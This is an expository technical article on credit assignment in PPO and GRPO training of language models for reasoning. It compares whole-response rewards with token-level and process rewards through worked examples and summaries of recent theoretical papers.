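# Whole-Response Rewards and Token-Level Rewards in PPO Training for Language-Model Reasoning

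## How PPO turns one score into an update for every token

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm, which means it lets a system act, scores the result, and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Language-model developers later adopted it to train chatbots on human preferences. They now use it, along with several simpler related algorithms, to train models to reason, which in practice means writing out a long solution to a mathematics or programming problem before giving the answer.

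In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks only the final answer. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the usual rule, a reward of 1 if the answer is equivalent to the known one and 0 otherwise. The whole response gets this one score, even when it is long. Zhang's survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) puts a solution to a grade-school problem at around 500 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word). On the 2025 AIME, a hard mathematics competition, the model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000.

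Training, however, changes the probability of each token separately, so the algorithm has to turn one reward into thousands of small increases or decreases in probability. Working out which tokens caused the final reward is called credit assignment, and current methods handle it quite differently, even when they share a name.

### A response as a sequence of choices

The standard approach treats a response as a sequence of decisions, one per token. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus every token generated so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the language model itself, with parameters $\theta$. The probability the model assigns to $a_t$ in state $s_t$ is $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$. The transition is deterministic, since the next state is $s_t$ with $a_t$ added to the end.

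Each action earns a reward $r_t$, which may be zero. The return $G_t$ is the sum of rewards from position $t$ onward:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less, but language-model training nearly always sets $\gamma$ to 1. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the score applies to the whole response, so there is no principled reason to give early tokens a smaller share of it.

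Two averages build on the return. The value $V(s_t)$ is the return to expect from a half-written response if the model carries on in its usual way. With a reward of 1 or 0 at the end and nothing else, this is just the chance of finishing with the right answer. The action value $Q(s_t, a_t)$ is the same expectation once the next token is fixed. Their difference is the advantage, which measures how much better a token is than the model's average choice at that point:

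$$A_t = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t)$$

The current state and the chosen token determine the next state, so $Q(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for that token plus the discounted value of the next state, $\gamma V(s_{t+1})$.

Suppose a model solves a certain problem half the time, and each step of its solution counts as one action to keep the example small. A sound set-up raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8. An arithmetic slip then cuts it to 0.2 rather than 0, because the model sometimes catches such slips. This time the model misses the slip, and the last step states a wrong answer. The true advantages are +0.3 for the set-up, −0.6 for the slip and −0.2 for the last step, but a training algorithm receives only the text and a reward of 0.

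### The policy gradient and the clip

The simplest way from a score to an update is the policy gradient. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. When one differentiates the expected reward, that sum survives:

$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes token $a_t$ more likely. The multiplier $\Psi_t$ sets how far to move in that direction, and a negative multiplier reverses it. In the simplest version, $\Psi_t$ is the total reward of the response, so one score gives every token an update with the same multiplier.

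This version is correct on average but very noisy. With rewards of 1 and 0, a failed response produces no update, and a successful one pushes up the probability of every token in it. Subtracting a baseline reduces the noise. If the model usually scores 0.5, a success then counts as +0.5 and a failure as −0.5. The baseline can be any quantity that does not depend on the token at position $t$. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1 whatever the parameters, so the gradient terms average to zero, and multiplying them by a constant does not change the average update. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, note that using the advantage itself as the multiplier gives almost the lowest possible variance. However, the advantage is unknown and has to be estimated.

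PPO keeps this scheme and limits how far each batch of responses can move the model. Generating responses is expensive, so it is tempting to take several gradient steps on the same batch. After the first step, though, the model is no longer the one that wrote the text. PPO tracks the change with a ratio:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\text{old}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

and maximizes

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

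Here $\pi_\text{old}$ is the model that generated the batch, $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage, and $\epsilon$ is a small number, often 0.2. The product $\rho_t \hat{A}_t$ grows when a good token becomes more likely or a bad one less likely. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the clip holds the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose a token had probability 0.10 when it was generated. If its advantage is positive, the objective increases as the probability rises to 0.12, then goes flat. If its advantage is negative, the objective increases as the probability falls to 0.08, then goes flat.

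Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms matters when a token's probability has moved in the wrong direction. For example, updates to other tokens may have lowered a good token's probability from 0.10 to 0.07. The minimum is then the unclipped term, so the gradient can still push the probability back up.

Schulman and colleagues tested this limit in the original experiments on seven simulated robotics tasks. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With clipping at 0.2, the average score was 0.82. With no clipping or other penalty, it was −0.39, which is worse than acting at random.

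The clip often has no effect in language-model training because, as Lambert points out, many runs take only one gradient step per batch. The ratio is then exactly 1, and PPO reduces to the ordinary policy gradient. Some runs take more steps per batch; DAPO, a 2025 training system, takes 16. In either case, which tokens deserve credit depends entirely on $\hat{A}_t$, not on the clip.

### Where the reward sits

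In the usual layout the score arrives with the last token and every earlier token gets zero. There is one addition, a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, typically a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, write the reward for each token as

$$r_t = -\beta\left(\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_\text{ref}(a_t \mid s_t)\right) + \begin{cases} R & \text{if } t \text{ is the last token} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

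where $R$ is the score of the whole response. If the model now finds a token twice as likely as the reference model did, the token costs $\beta \log 2$, or about 0.035 at the setting of $\beta = 0.05$ that Ivison and colleagues used. A token that has become less likely earns a small bonus. Averaged over the model's own choices, the difference in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and so the whole term goes by the name of KL penalty. Its job is to stop the model from degenerating into odd text that happens to score well.

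So PPO code does contain a different reward for every token, but this can be misleading because the penalty compares two models and doesn't measure whether a step is right. A false equation receives no larger penalty than a true one if both models assign it the same probability. According to Lambert, many recent recipes for reasoning drop the penalty.

### The critic

When only the last token carries a real reward, standard PPO relies on the critic to give different tokens different advantages. The critic is a second network that predicts the expected final reward from a partly written response. It is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number at each position. Developers start it from a copy of the reward model or of the initial language model, and train it alongside the policy to minimize the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}(V(s_t) - G_t)^2$.

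With no KL penalty, the critic's training target $G_t$ equals the score $R$ at every position in a response. The critic can still learn different predictions for different positions because it trains on many responses. If responses that open in a certain way mostly end in a right answer, its prediction after such an opening should be high. A drop in the prediction between two tokens suggests that something went wrong there.

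Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), from the 2015 paper by Schulman and colleagues, is the usual method for turning these predictions into advantages. Its building block is the change in the prediction over one token, plus any reward at that token:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

If the critic were exact, $\delta_t$ would be the true advantage. Since it is not, one can wait longer before relying on it. Adding up $\delta$ over two tokens gives

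$$\hat{A}_t^{(2)} = \delta_t + \gamma\delta_{t+1} = \left[\gamma^2 V(s_{t+2}) - V(s_t)\right] + \left[r_t + \gamma r_{t+1}\right]$$

The prediction in the middle, $V(s_{t+1})$, cancels. Over $k$ tokens all the intermediate predictions cancel, and the estimate uses $k$ actual rewards and one prediction at the far end. GAE takes a weighted average over every $k$, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ each time:

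$$\hat{A}_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \lambda^{k-1}\hat{A}_t^{(k)}$$

To simplify this, count how often each $\delta$ appears. $\delta_t$ is in every term, so its total weight is $(1-\lambda)(1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \cdots) = 1$. $\gamma\delta_{t+1}$ is in every term except $\hat{A}_t^{(1)}$, so its weight is $\lambda$. The pattern continues, and the result is

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

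At $\lambda = 0$, a token's advantage is just $\delta_t$, which depends on the critic's predictions immediately before and after that token. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is $G_t - V(s_t)$, the actual return minus the critic's prediction. For the failed solution described earlier, with an exact critic, $\gamma = 1$ and no KL penalty, the estimates are as follows.

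| Step | Chance of success | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.95$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound set-up | 0.5 → 0.8 | +0.30 | −0.45 | −0.50 |
| Arithmetic slip | 0.8 → 0.2 | −0.60 | −0.79 | −0.80 |
| Wrong final answer | 0.2 → 0 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

At $\lambda = 1$, the sound set-up gets a negative advantage only because this response failed. Of all the responses that begin with the same set-up, the 80% that succeed give it +0.5 and the 20% that fail give it −0.5, so its average advantage is +0.3, which is the true value. The error in a single response is therefore sampling error, and averaging over more responses reduces it.

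Setting $\lambda = 0$ creates a different problem. Suppose the critic's prediction stays at 0.8 after the slip and changes only when the wrong answer appears. The slip then gets an advantage of 0, and the final step gets the entire penalty of −0.8. Sampling more responses does not help if the critic keeps making that mistake. Schulman and colleagues call bias "more pernicious" than variance because even unlimited data may leave the algorithm at a poor solution. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is correct on average however bad the critic is, but it has higher variance.

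A common setting for language models is 0.95, which shrinks the weight on the final reward by 5% with each token of distance. A token 100 places before the end therefore receives the reward at a weight of about 0.6%. In a solution of several thousand tokens, nearly all of the training signal for the early tokens comes through the critic's predictions, so those predictions need to be good. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) found that these predictions are often poor on mathematical reasoning.

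### Three designs under similar names

Much of the confusion in this literature comes from treating two choices as one: what the reward applies to, and how the algorithm computes advantages from it. Three combinations of these choices matter here.

**The same score on every token.** The best-known method of this type is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO has no critic. For each question the model writes a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, and every token of response $i$ gets the advantage

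$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

If one response in eight is right, each of its tokens gets an advantage of about +2.6, and each token in the other seven gets about −0.38. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If half the group succeeded, the set-up, the slip and the final answer in the table's failed solution would all get −1.

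GRPO saves memory and compute by removing the critic, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes is typically as large as the model in training. The group average works as a baseline because it estimates the value of the prompt, but it does not estimate the value of any later point in the response. GRPO also moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into the loss. Critic-free PPO is a simpler version that keeps the clipped objective and applies the whole-response score to every token.

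Standard PPO uses one score at the end of each response, as GRPO does, but its tokens get different advantages because the critic's prediction changes over the course of the response.

With **a separate reward for each token or step**, $r_t$ can score the response partway through. A common source of these rewards is a process reward model, which is trained to score the individual steps of a solution. Finer rewards do not require a critic. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes a version of GRPO that normalizes step scores across the group and gives each token the sum of the normalized scores from the steps that follow.

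The usual terms for supervision describe the reward, not the advantage. Outcome supervision gives a response one score, usually for whether its final answer is correct. Process supervision scores each reasoning step, and token-level supervision gives each token its own reward or weight. Standard PPO therefore counts as outcome supervision, even though its advantages vary from token to token.

The difference matters because a critic can only predict the reward it learns from. Suppose a solution contains an invalid step, and solutions with that step reach the right answer as often as any others. An exact critic will correctly show no drop at that step, because the chance of reward did not fall. A reward that accounts for the invalid step can correct this flaw, but better credit assignment cannot. The complaint that whole-response rewards credit the wrong tokens may therefore refer to poor credit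 assignment or to a reward that misses the flaw, and these problems have different remedies.

Papers use "vanilla PPO" for two different methods. The 2024 paper on RLMEC, a method that trains on token-level rewards from a second model, uses it for PPO without a critic, where every token gets the same score. Other papers use it for standard PPO with a critic, which gives each token a separate advantage. A gain over "vanilla PPO" may therefore be a gain over a method with no credit assignment at all or over one that already has token-level advantages, so readers have to check the baseline's description for a critic.

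### What developers use in 2026

Wolfe, in an overview of the field, calls outcome rewards the most common choice in recent training. Zhang, whose survey covers papers up to the end of July 2026, likewise writes that reinforcement learning for language models "increasingly relies on sparse outcome rewards". Lambert describes GRPO as having "great popularity" for reasoning. He also covers two successors, GSPO and CISPO, which change how the probability ratio enters the update but keep the group-relative advantage, so they too give every token of a response the same score. He says much of the recent work aims to keep very large models stable during training rather than to assign credit more finely.

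None of these papers includes a count of models by method, so this describes a tendency in the field, not a measured share. The group baseline also has exceptions. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* presents a method that uses one response per prompt instead of a group. The method beat GRPO and its variants on coding and reasoning benchmarks, and its developers used it to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

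## When a whole-response reward credits the wrong step

The usual argument for token-level rewards starts with an objection to how a single score credits the individual steps of a response. The RLMEC paper gives this objection as a reason for scoring tokens separately. The objection has the following premises.

1. A long response usually mixes sound and faulty steps.
2. The response receives one score.
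3. Training applies that score to every token.
4. Training therefore reinforces the faulty steps of successful responses and suppresses the sound steps of failed ones.

The proposed remedy is a separate reward for each step or token.

Premise 3 is true of GRPO and critic-free PPO but not of standard PPO. The argument has a larger gap between line 4 and the remedy, because line 4 describes a single response, while a model learns from many thousands. Some errors in assigning credit cancel out across those responses, but others do not.

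### A two-step example

Suppose a solution has two steps, and the model gets each one right half the time, independently. The answer is always right if both steps are right, and always wrong if exactly one step is wrong. If both steps are wrong, the errors cancel in a fifth of cases (two dropped minus signs, for example) and the answer is right. The four combinations are equally common, so the model's initial chance of reward is (1 + 0 + 0 + 0.2)/4 = 0.3.

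Suppose a response with a good first step and a bad second one receives a reward of 0. An algorithm that subtracts the baseline of 0.3 and applies the result to the whole response gives both steps an advantage of −0.3. The first step's true advantage is +0.2, because it raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.5. The second step's is −0.5, because it lowers that chance from 0.5 to 0.

Over many responses, the good first step receives the correct credit on average. Half of the responses that open with it succeed and give it +0.7, and the other half fail and give it −0.3, for an average of +0.2. The −0.3 above was sampling error. Averaging out this error can take many responses, because individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error falls to 0.1 after 25 of these responses and to 0.01 after 2,500.

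Averaging does not fix the problem after a bad first step, where the chance of success is 0.1. A good second step then guarantees failure because nothing cancels the earlier error, so its true advantage is −0.1. A bad second step raises the chance to 0.2, so its true advantage is +0.1. Exact credit therefore makes a second mistake more likely after the first, and more data only makes the estimate of +0.1 more precise. This flaw goes unseen because the reward depends on whether the step helps to reach the answer, regardless of whether the step is correct.

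After a bad first step, an algorithm that applies one score to both steps favours a bad second step over a good one by 0.2, just as the true advantages do. Its individual values are different, averaging −0.1 for the bad second step and −0.3 for the good one. Both are negative, but the probabilities of the two options must add up to 1, so only the difference matters.

### What an exact critic repairs

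The table below compares GAE with assigning a single score to both steps. The values hold for an exact critic, $\gamma = 1$ and no KL penalty. Each cell lists the first step's advantage, then the second's.

| Steps | Share of responses | Reward | Same score on both | GAE, $\lambda = 1$ | GAE, $\lambda = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, good | 25% | 1 | +0.7, +0.7 | +0.7, +0.5 | +0.2, +0.5 |
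| Good, bad | 25% | 0 | −0.3, −0.3 | −0.3, −0.5 | +0.2, −0.5 |
| Bad, good | 25% | 0 | −0.3, −0.3 | −0.3, −0.1 | −0.2, −0.1 |
| Bad, bad | 20% | 0 | −0.3, −0.3 | −0.3, −0.1 | −0.2, −0.1 |
| Bad, bad (errors cancel) | 5% | 1 | +0.7, +0.7 | +0.7, +0.9 | −0.2, +0.9 |

At $\lambda = 0$, the good-bad response gets its true advantages without averaging. At $\lambda = 1$, the critic corrects only the second step's advantage, and the good first step is still penalized for what came after it. The last row shows the reverse, where two errors cancel and the bad first step gets an advantage of +0.7 at $\lambda = 1$ but −0.2 at $\lambda = 0$.

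Neither setting affects the unseen flaw. The second mistake gets +0.9 when it cancels the first and −0.1 when it doesn't, so its average is +0.1 under both settings.

In this example the flaw does little lasting harm. Good first steps have a positive advantage, so training makes bad first steps rare, and a mistake is rewarded only after a bad first step. The harm can be much greater with a weaker starting model. In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) analysed a closely related case in which a model chooses between two operations at each of two steps. Two right choices always pass the answer check, one right and one wrong choice always fail, and two wrong choices pass on half the prompts.

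Let $p$ be the probability that the model makes the right choice at the other step. A right choice at this step succeeds with probability $p$, and a wrong one with probability $(1-p)/2$. The right choice is more likely to succeed only if $p$ is above 1/3. Barzilai and colleagues proved that a model starting above 1/3 learns to succeed every time. A model starting below 1/3 learns to make both wrong choices, and its success rate settles at one half. The proof assumes unlimited responses per update, so sampling error does not cause the failure.

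For the example above, the same calculation gives a threshold of 1/6, well below the model's starting point of 1/2. The analysis assumes that the model's choice depends on the position of the step and not on the text so far. This simplification may matter, because a real model's choice can depend on what it wrote in the first step, so it can learn one continuation for good openings and another for bad ones.

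Their general result has the same form. On average, training makes a choice more likely exactly when that choice has a better chance of passing the check than the alternatives. The formula does not account for whether the reasoning is sound. There is also a theorem that GRPO favours correct reasoning, but it assumes that correct reasoning succeeds more often.

### Why one score gives the right gradient on average

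The averaging in the example is an instance of a general result, which He, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, call the Trajectory Policy Gradient Theorem. Suppose each token has a true reward $r_t$ that nobody can observe, and the score of a response of $T$ tokens is the sum of these rewards. With no discounting, one can split the score at any token:

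$$R = \underbrace{r_1 + \cdots + r_{t-1}}_{\text{before token } t} + \underbrace{r_t + \cdots + r_T}_{\text{from token } t \text{ onward}}$$

A correct update for token $t$ should use only the rewards from $t$ onward. But the earlier rewards do not depend on which token the model picks at $t$, so they act as a baseline and contribute zero to the average update. The later rewards average to $Q(s_t, a_t)$. If $g_t$ is the gradient of token $t$'s log-probability, then

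$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t R\, g_t\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t Q(s_t, a_t)\, g_t\right]$$

The left side uses one score for the whole response, and the right side uses the true token-level values. He et al. conclude that GRPO, PPO and similar methods have a "capability of token-level modeling", by which they mean that the gradient is correct on average.

Such a gradient can still be very noisy. The exact formula uses the mean score over all continuations of a partly written response, but GRPO uses the score of a single continuation. GRPO also adds noise by using the same baseline throughout a response. In the example, the baseline stays at 0.3 even after a bad first step, when the chance of success is only 0.1. For this reason, He and colleagues expect PPO to have an advantage over GRPO on reasoning tasks if PPO's critic is initialized well.

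The theorem also applies less directly to standard PPO than to GRPO. At the usual settings of $\lambda$, an inaccurate critic biases the gradient, so the guarantee fully holds only when $\lambda = 1$ or the critic is exact. The proof also leaves out PPO's clipping.

A remark in the same paper is more useful for judging experiments. If a developer has an error detector that locates every mistake exactly, the developer can place a penalty at each mistake, or add all the penalties to the final score and apply the total to every token. By the theorem, both methods give the same gradient on average.

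Suppose we subtract 0.5 from the total score for each bad step in the two-step example. After a bad first step, a good second step now leads to a total score of −0.5, while a bad second step leads to 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8 on average. The whole-response score now favours the good step by 0.3, so penalising bad steps is enough to fix the flaw. Putting the penalty at the right token would reduce the noise but wouldn't change the direction of the average update.

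He and colleagues ask why earlier papers reported gains from token-level rewards. A method that uses these rewards may outperform plain PPO because it assigns credit better, or because the model that supplies the rewards adds information. Comparing the method with plain PPO doesn't show which of these caused the gain.

### How much data outcome supervision needs

An unbiased gradient is of little use if reducing its noise takes an impractical number of responses. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) asked how much more data a learner needs when it sees only each response's total reward (outcome supervision) instead of a reward for each step (process supervision). They proved that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps.

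Their learner has a fixed dataset of trajectories, each with a total reward and no step rewards. The method splits the dataset in half. On one half, it fits a model of step rewards by least squares, choosing the model whose sums best match the observed totals. It then uses this model to fill in the missing step rewards on the other half, and hands the result to any existing algorithm that needs them. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the error in the estimated reward of a policy $\pi$ satisfies

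$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}(\pi,\pi_{\text{off}})\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{|\mathcal{D}_O|}}$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's true expected reward, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is its expected reward under the fitted reward model. $H$ is the number of steps, $|\mathcal{D}_O|$ is the number of trajectories, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward models, and $\lesssim$ hides a constant. $C_{\text{sa}}$ measures coverage as the largest factor by which $\pi$ takes some action in some state more often than $\pi_{\text{off}}$, the policy that produced the data.

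For a fixed error, the bound on the number of trajectories required grows as $H^3$, so doubling the length $H$ multiplies it by eight. This growth is substantial, but far slower than exponential growth.

The proof shows that totals can reveal step rewards by using states that many trajectories share. A fitted model could overrate the beginning of a single trajectory, underrate the ending by the same amount, and still get the total right. But if many beginnings lead to the same state, and the same endings follow all of them, errors that differ between beginnings cannot cancel in every combination. A model that gets nearly all the totals right must therefore make nearly the same error on every beginning that leads to a common state.

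This reasoning is much weaker for language models. If the state is the entire text so far, only one sequence of tokens leads to each state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, in a discussion of training on preference pairs, that $C_{\text{sa}}$ then essentially reduces to a ratio between the probabilities of whole responses. Such ratios grow quickly. If the old policy made each of 20 choices with probability 0.5 and the new one makes them with probability 0.9, the ratio for the whole response is $1.8^{20}$, or about 127,000. Process supervision has the same problem, because its guarantees depend on the same coefficient. The comparison between process supervision and whole-response rewards still holds, but both of the numbers being compared are enormous.

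PPO trains on fresh responses rather than a fixed dataset. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to that setting. Its algorithm needs a number of samples proportional to $H^3$ and to a coverage measure for the task, which is at most about $H$ times as many as a comparable method that uses step rewards. Unlike PPO, the algorithm searches jointly over value functions and reward models, and picks optimistic estimates to encourage exploration.

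Chen and colleagues also found a two-step case where outcome supervision is exponentially worse than step rewards. The reward depends on $d$ unknown parameters. The number of episodes needed grows roughly as $d^2$ with step rewards, but exponentially in $d$ with only totals. The gap arises because the reward function is hard to infer from sums, not because the episodes are long.

### The assumption that step rewards add up

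All three papers assume that the score of a response equals the sum of its true step rewards. An answer checker can always meet this condition trivially, with a reward of zero for every step except the last. The theorems then apply, but only to the goal of reaching a right answer. They do not show that training on answers teaches a model to write valid steps.

In the two-step example, no choice of step rewards avoids the problem. After a bad first step with reward $r_1$, the totals require

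$$r_1 + r_2(\text{bad}) = 0.2 \quad\text{and}\quad r_1 + r_2(\text{good}) = 0$$

Subtracting one from the other gives a bad second step 0.2 more reward than a good one, whatever $r_1$ is. A learner that recovers the step rewards perfectly from the totals will therefore also give the bad step the higher reward. Step rewards that measured validity would not fit the assumption. With one point per valid step, the totals for the four combinations are 2, 1, 1 and 0, while the average scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0.2.

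The same limit applies to step rewards estimated from rollouts, which are extra continuations sampled from partway through a response. Jia and colleagues proved that the advantage function of any policy can serve as a step reward and leads to the same best policy as the original reward, whereas using $Q$ values can fail. This result is useful if the original reward measures the right thing. If the original reward has an unseen flaw, the advantages have it too, and the second mistake still receives +0.1.

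How much crediting the wrong step matters depends on how closely the correctness of answers tracks the correctness of the reasoning. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses information theory to analyze this for a model that writes out its thinking before predicting an outcome. Thinking that predicts the outcome well must contain information about the steps if their correctness largely determines the outcome, but it need not contain any if the connection is loose.

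Adding up validity labels also has a drawback, which *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) illustrates with a 100-step chain. A chain with one fatal error still receives 99% of the maximum score. If each step is correct with probability 0.99, independently of the others, chains average 99 correct steps, but only 37% of them are correct throughout.

### Results in which the gap grows with length

Several 2026 papers find that whole-response rewards fall further behind as chains get longer, in some cases exponentially. Their results rely on quite different mechanisms, only some of which involve credit assignment.

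*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest exponential result. It considers a task with $n$ subproblems, each of which the model solves with probability $p$ once it has solved the earlier ones. It compares how three kinds of reward affect the policy gradient's signal-to-noise ratio, which is the size of the average update relative to its random variation. With a reward only for complete success, the ratio shrinks exponentially, as $p^{n/2}$. With one score for the whole response, equal to the fraction of subproblems solved, it shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$ under some regularity conditions. With a separate reward for each turn, it shrinks no faster than $1/\log n$, and it can grow when the subproblems are independent.

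The chance of complete success is $p^n$, so $p^{n/2}$ is the square root of the success rate. At $p = 0.9$ and $n = 100$, the model succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts, and nearly every response carries no information. But a 100-part task and a 10-part task give the same ratio, up to constants, if the model solves each 30% of the time. So the exponential penalty applies to problems that the model almost never solves, and developers can partly avoid it by choosing easier ones.

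The theorem also distinguishes giving partial credit from giving tokens different scores, two changes that other comparisons combine. Much of the improvement comes from partial credit, even when every token still gets the same score. Fu and colleagues tested this with the small model Qwen3-1.7B on GSM-Infinite, a set of synthetic mathematics problems with adjustable length. A Gemini model compared each response with the reference solution and counted how many intermediate results the response had reached. The table gives success rates after the same amount of training.

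| Training signal | Length 8 | Length 16 | Length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.134 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Final answer only | 0.684 | 0.084 | 0.091 |
| Partial credit, one score per response | 0.758 | 0.334 | 0.089 |
| Partial credit for each segment | 0.652 | 0.415 | 0.191 |
| Logical consistency of each segment | 0.329 | 0.075 | 0.080 |

At length 16, partial credit for the whole response raised the success rate from 0.084 to 0.334, and scoring each segment separately added another 0.081. At length 24, partial credit for the whole response did not help, and the entire gain came from scoring segments. At length 8, scoring segments was slightly worse than rewarding the final answer alone. The setup in the last row also used segment-level rewards but did worse than final-answer rewards at every length, so what a step score measures can matter more than how finely it divides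 the response.

Partial credit has an advantage here because the judge is given the reference solution, while an answer checker is given only the answer. The benefit was also less clear on real competition problems. A larger Qwen model trained with partial credit scored lower than with GRPO on the 2025 AIME (0.535 against 0.560) but higher on HMMT, another competition (0.379 against 0.354).

This reward does not correct undetected flaws either. Without an adjustment, partial credit could make a long failed attempt worth more than a short success by another route. To prevent that, Fu and colleagues give every response that reaches the right answer full credit for all the intermediate results, which keeps the best policy the same as under the outcome reward. However, a response that reaches the right answer because its errors cancel also gets full credit.

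Barzilai and colleagues show that the number of updates grows only as the square of the number of steps, apart from logarithmic factors, if the right choice at every step improves the chance of success by a fixed margin. This is consistent with the exponential result because they count updates, not responses. For each prompt, their procedure keeps sampling until a response passes the check, and the bound does not include this sampling. Suppose each of 50 steps is right half the time, and each wrong step halves the chance of passing. The overall chance of passing is then $0.75^{50}$, so one success takes about 1.8 million responses on average.

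Their analysis also shows that even the number of updates can become exponential, as in a parity problem, where the model must learn which bits of a string to multiply together. Including one wrong bit makes the result no better than a coin toss, so a nearly correct procedure earns no more reward on average than guessing. For a model that starts by choosing at random, the margin for a right choice is $1/2^{d-1}$ with $d$ bits, or about one in 500,000 for 20 bits. The authors consider such problems unlikely in practice, since partly correct reasoning usually improves a language model's chances of answering correctly. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) shows, for a simplified model, that the gradient from outcome rewards shrinks exponentially with length if the model barely distinguishes between its options at each step.

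Emadi gives a different reason for expecting trouble with long chains, namely that the influence of early steps fades. Take two hypotheses, that step $t$ of $H$ is good and that it is bad. To tell them apart from final outcomes alone, with a total error of at most $\varepsilon$, one needs at least

$$n \geq \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

responses, as long as the denominator is at most 1. $\Delta^2$ measures how much the two hypotheses differ right after the step, and $\eta$ is the largest share of that difference that can survive each later step. With $\eta = 0.9$, $\Delta^2 = 0.1$ and a million responses, outcomes can at best reveal the quality of steps up to about 110 places before the end. With $\eta = 0.7$, the limit is about 32. On this view, a critic that makes nearly constant predictions for early steps may be doing as well as the data allow.

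The bound requires $\eta < 1$, and there is no decay if each state leads to its own distinct successor. Emadi argues that language models do lose information, because many different texts express the same content and random sampling makes the consequences of earlier steps harder to distinguish. This setting falls outside the bounded-coverage case of Jia and colleagues because their coefficient grows exponentially here.

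However, a step whose influence has faded also has little effect on the reward. At 110 steps with $\eta = 0.9$, the same inequality limits the difference between a good and a bad step to about 0.05 percentage points of success, for a success rate near one half. Missing such a small true advantage does little harm if the goal is only right answers. It is a problem if every step must be valid, because an early mistake that later steps nearly always repair is almost undetectable from the reward.

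Emadi also argues that sampling more responses from the same starting point helps less than one might expect. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.2, 500 responses are worth only about 5 independent ones. But GRPO normally draws its responses to a given prompt independently, in which case this limit does not apply.

Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), claims a smaller gap. For chains of $n$ steps, it claims that outcome supervision needs about $n/\ln n$ times as many examples, which is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100. The claim is about training a verifier that judges finished chains, not a model that writes them. It also requires that different models can produce the same distribution of answers through different intermediate steps. A gap of this size would be compatible with the theorem of Jia and colleagues, which allows polynomial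 factors.

The derivation is doubtful, though. With $T$ examples and a complexity measure $d$, the stated upper bound on error under process supervision is $dn\ln(T/n)/T$, and the stated lower bound under outcome supervision is $dn\ln(T)/T$. The proof sketch combines these bounds, but they differ only inside the logarithm, so combining them does not produce a factor of $n/\ln n$. Guo also acknowledges that the bounds are too loose to be informative at practical training sizes for an 8-billion-parameter model. The ratio measured in the thesis is better evidence. It was 4.8 on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, for chains averaging 14.3 steps.

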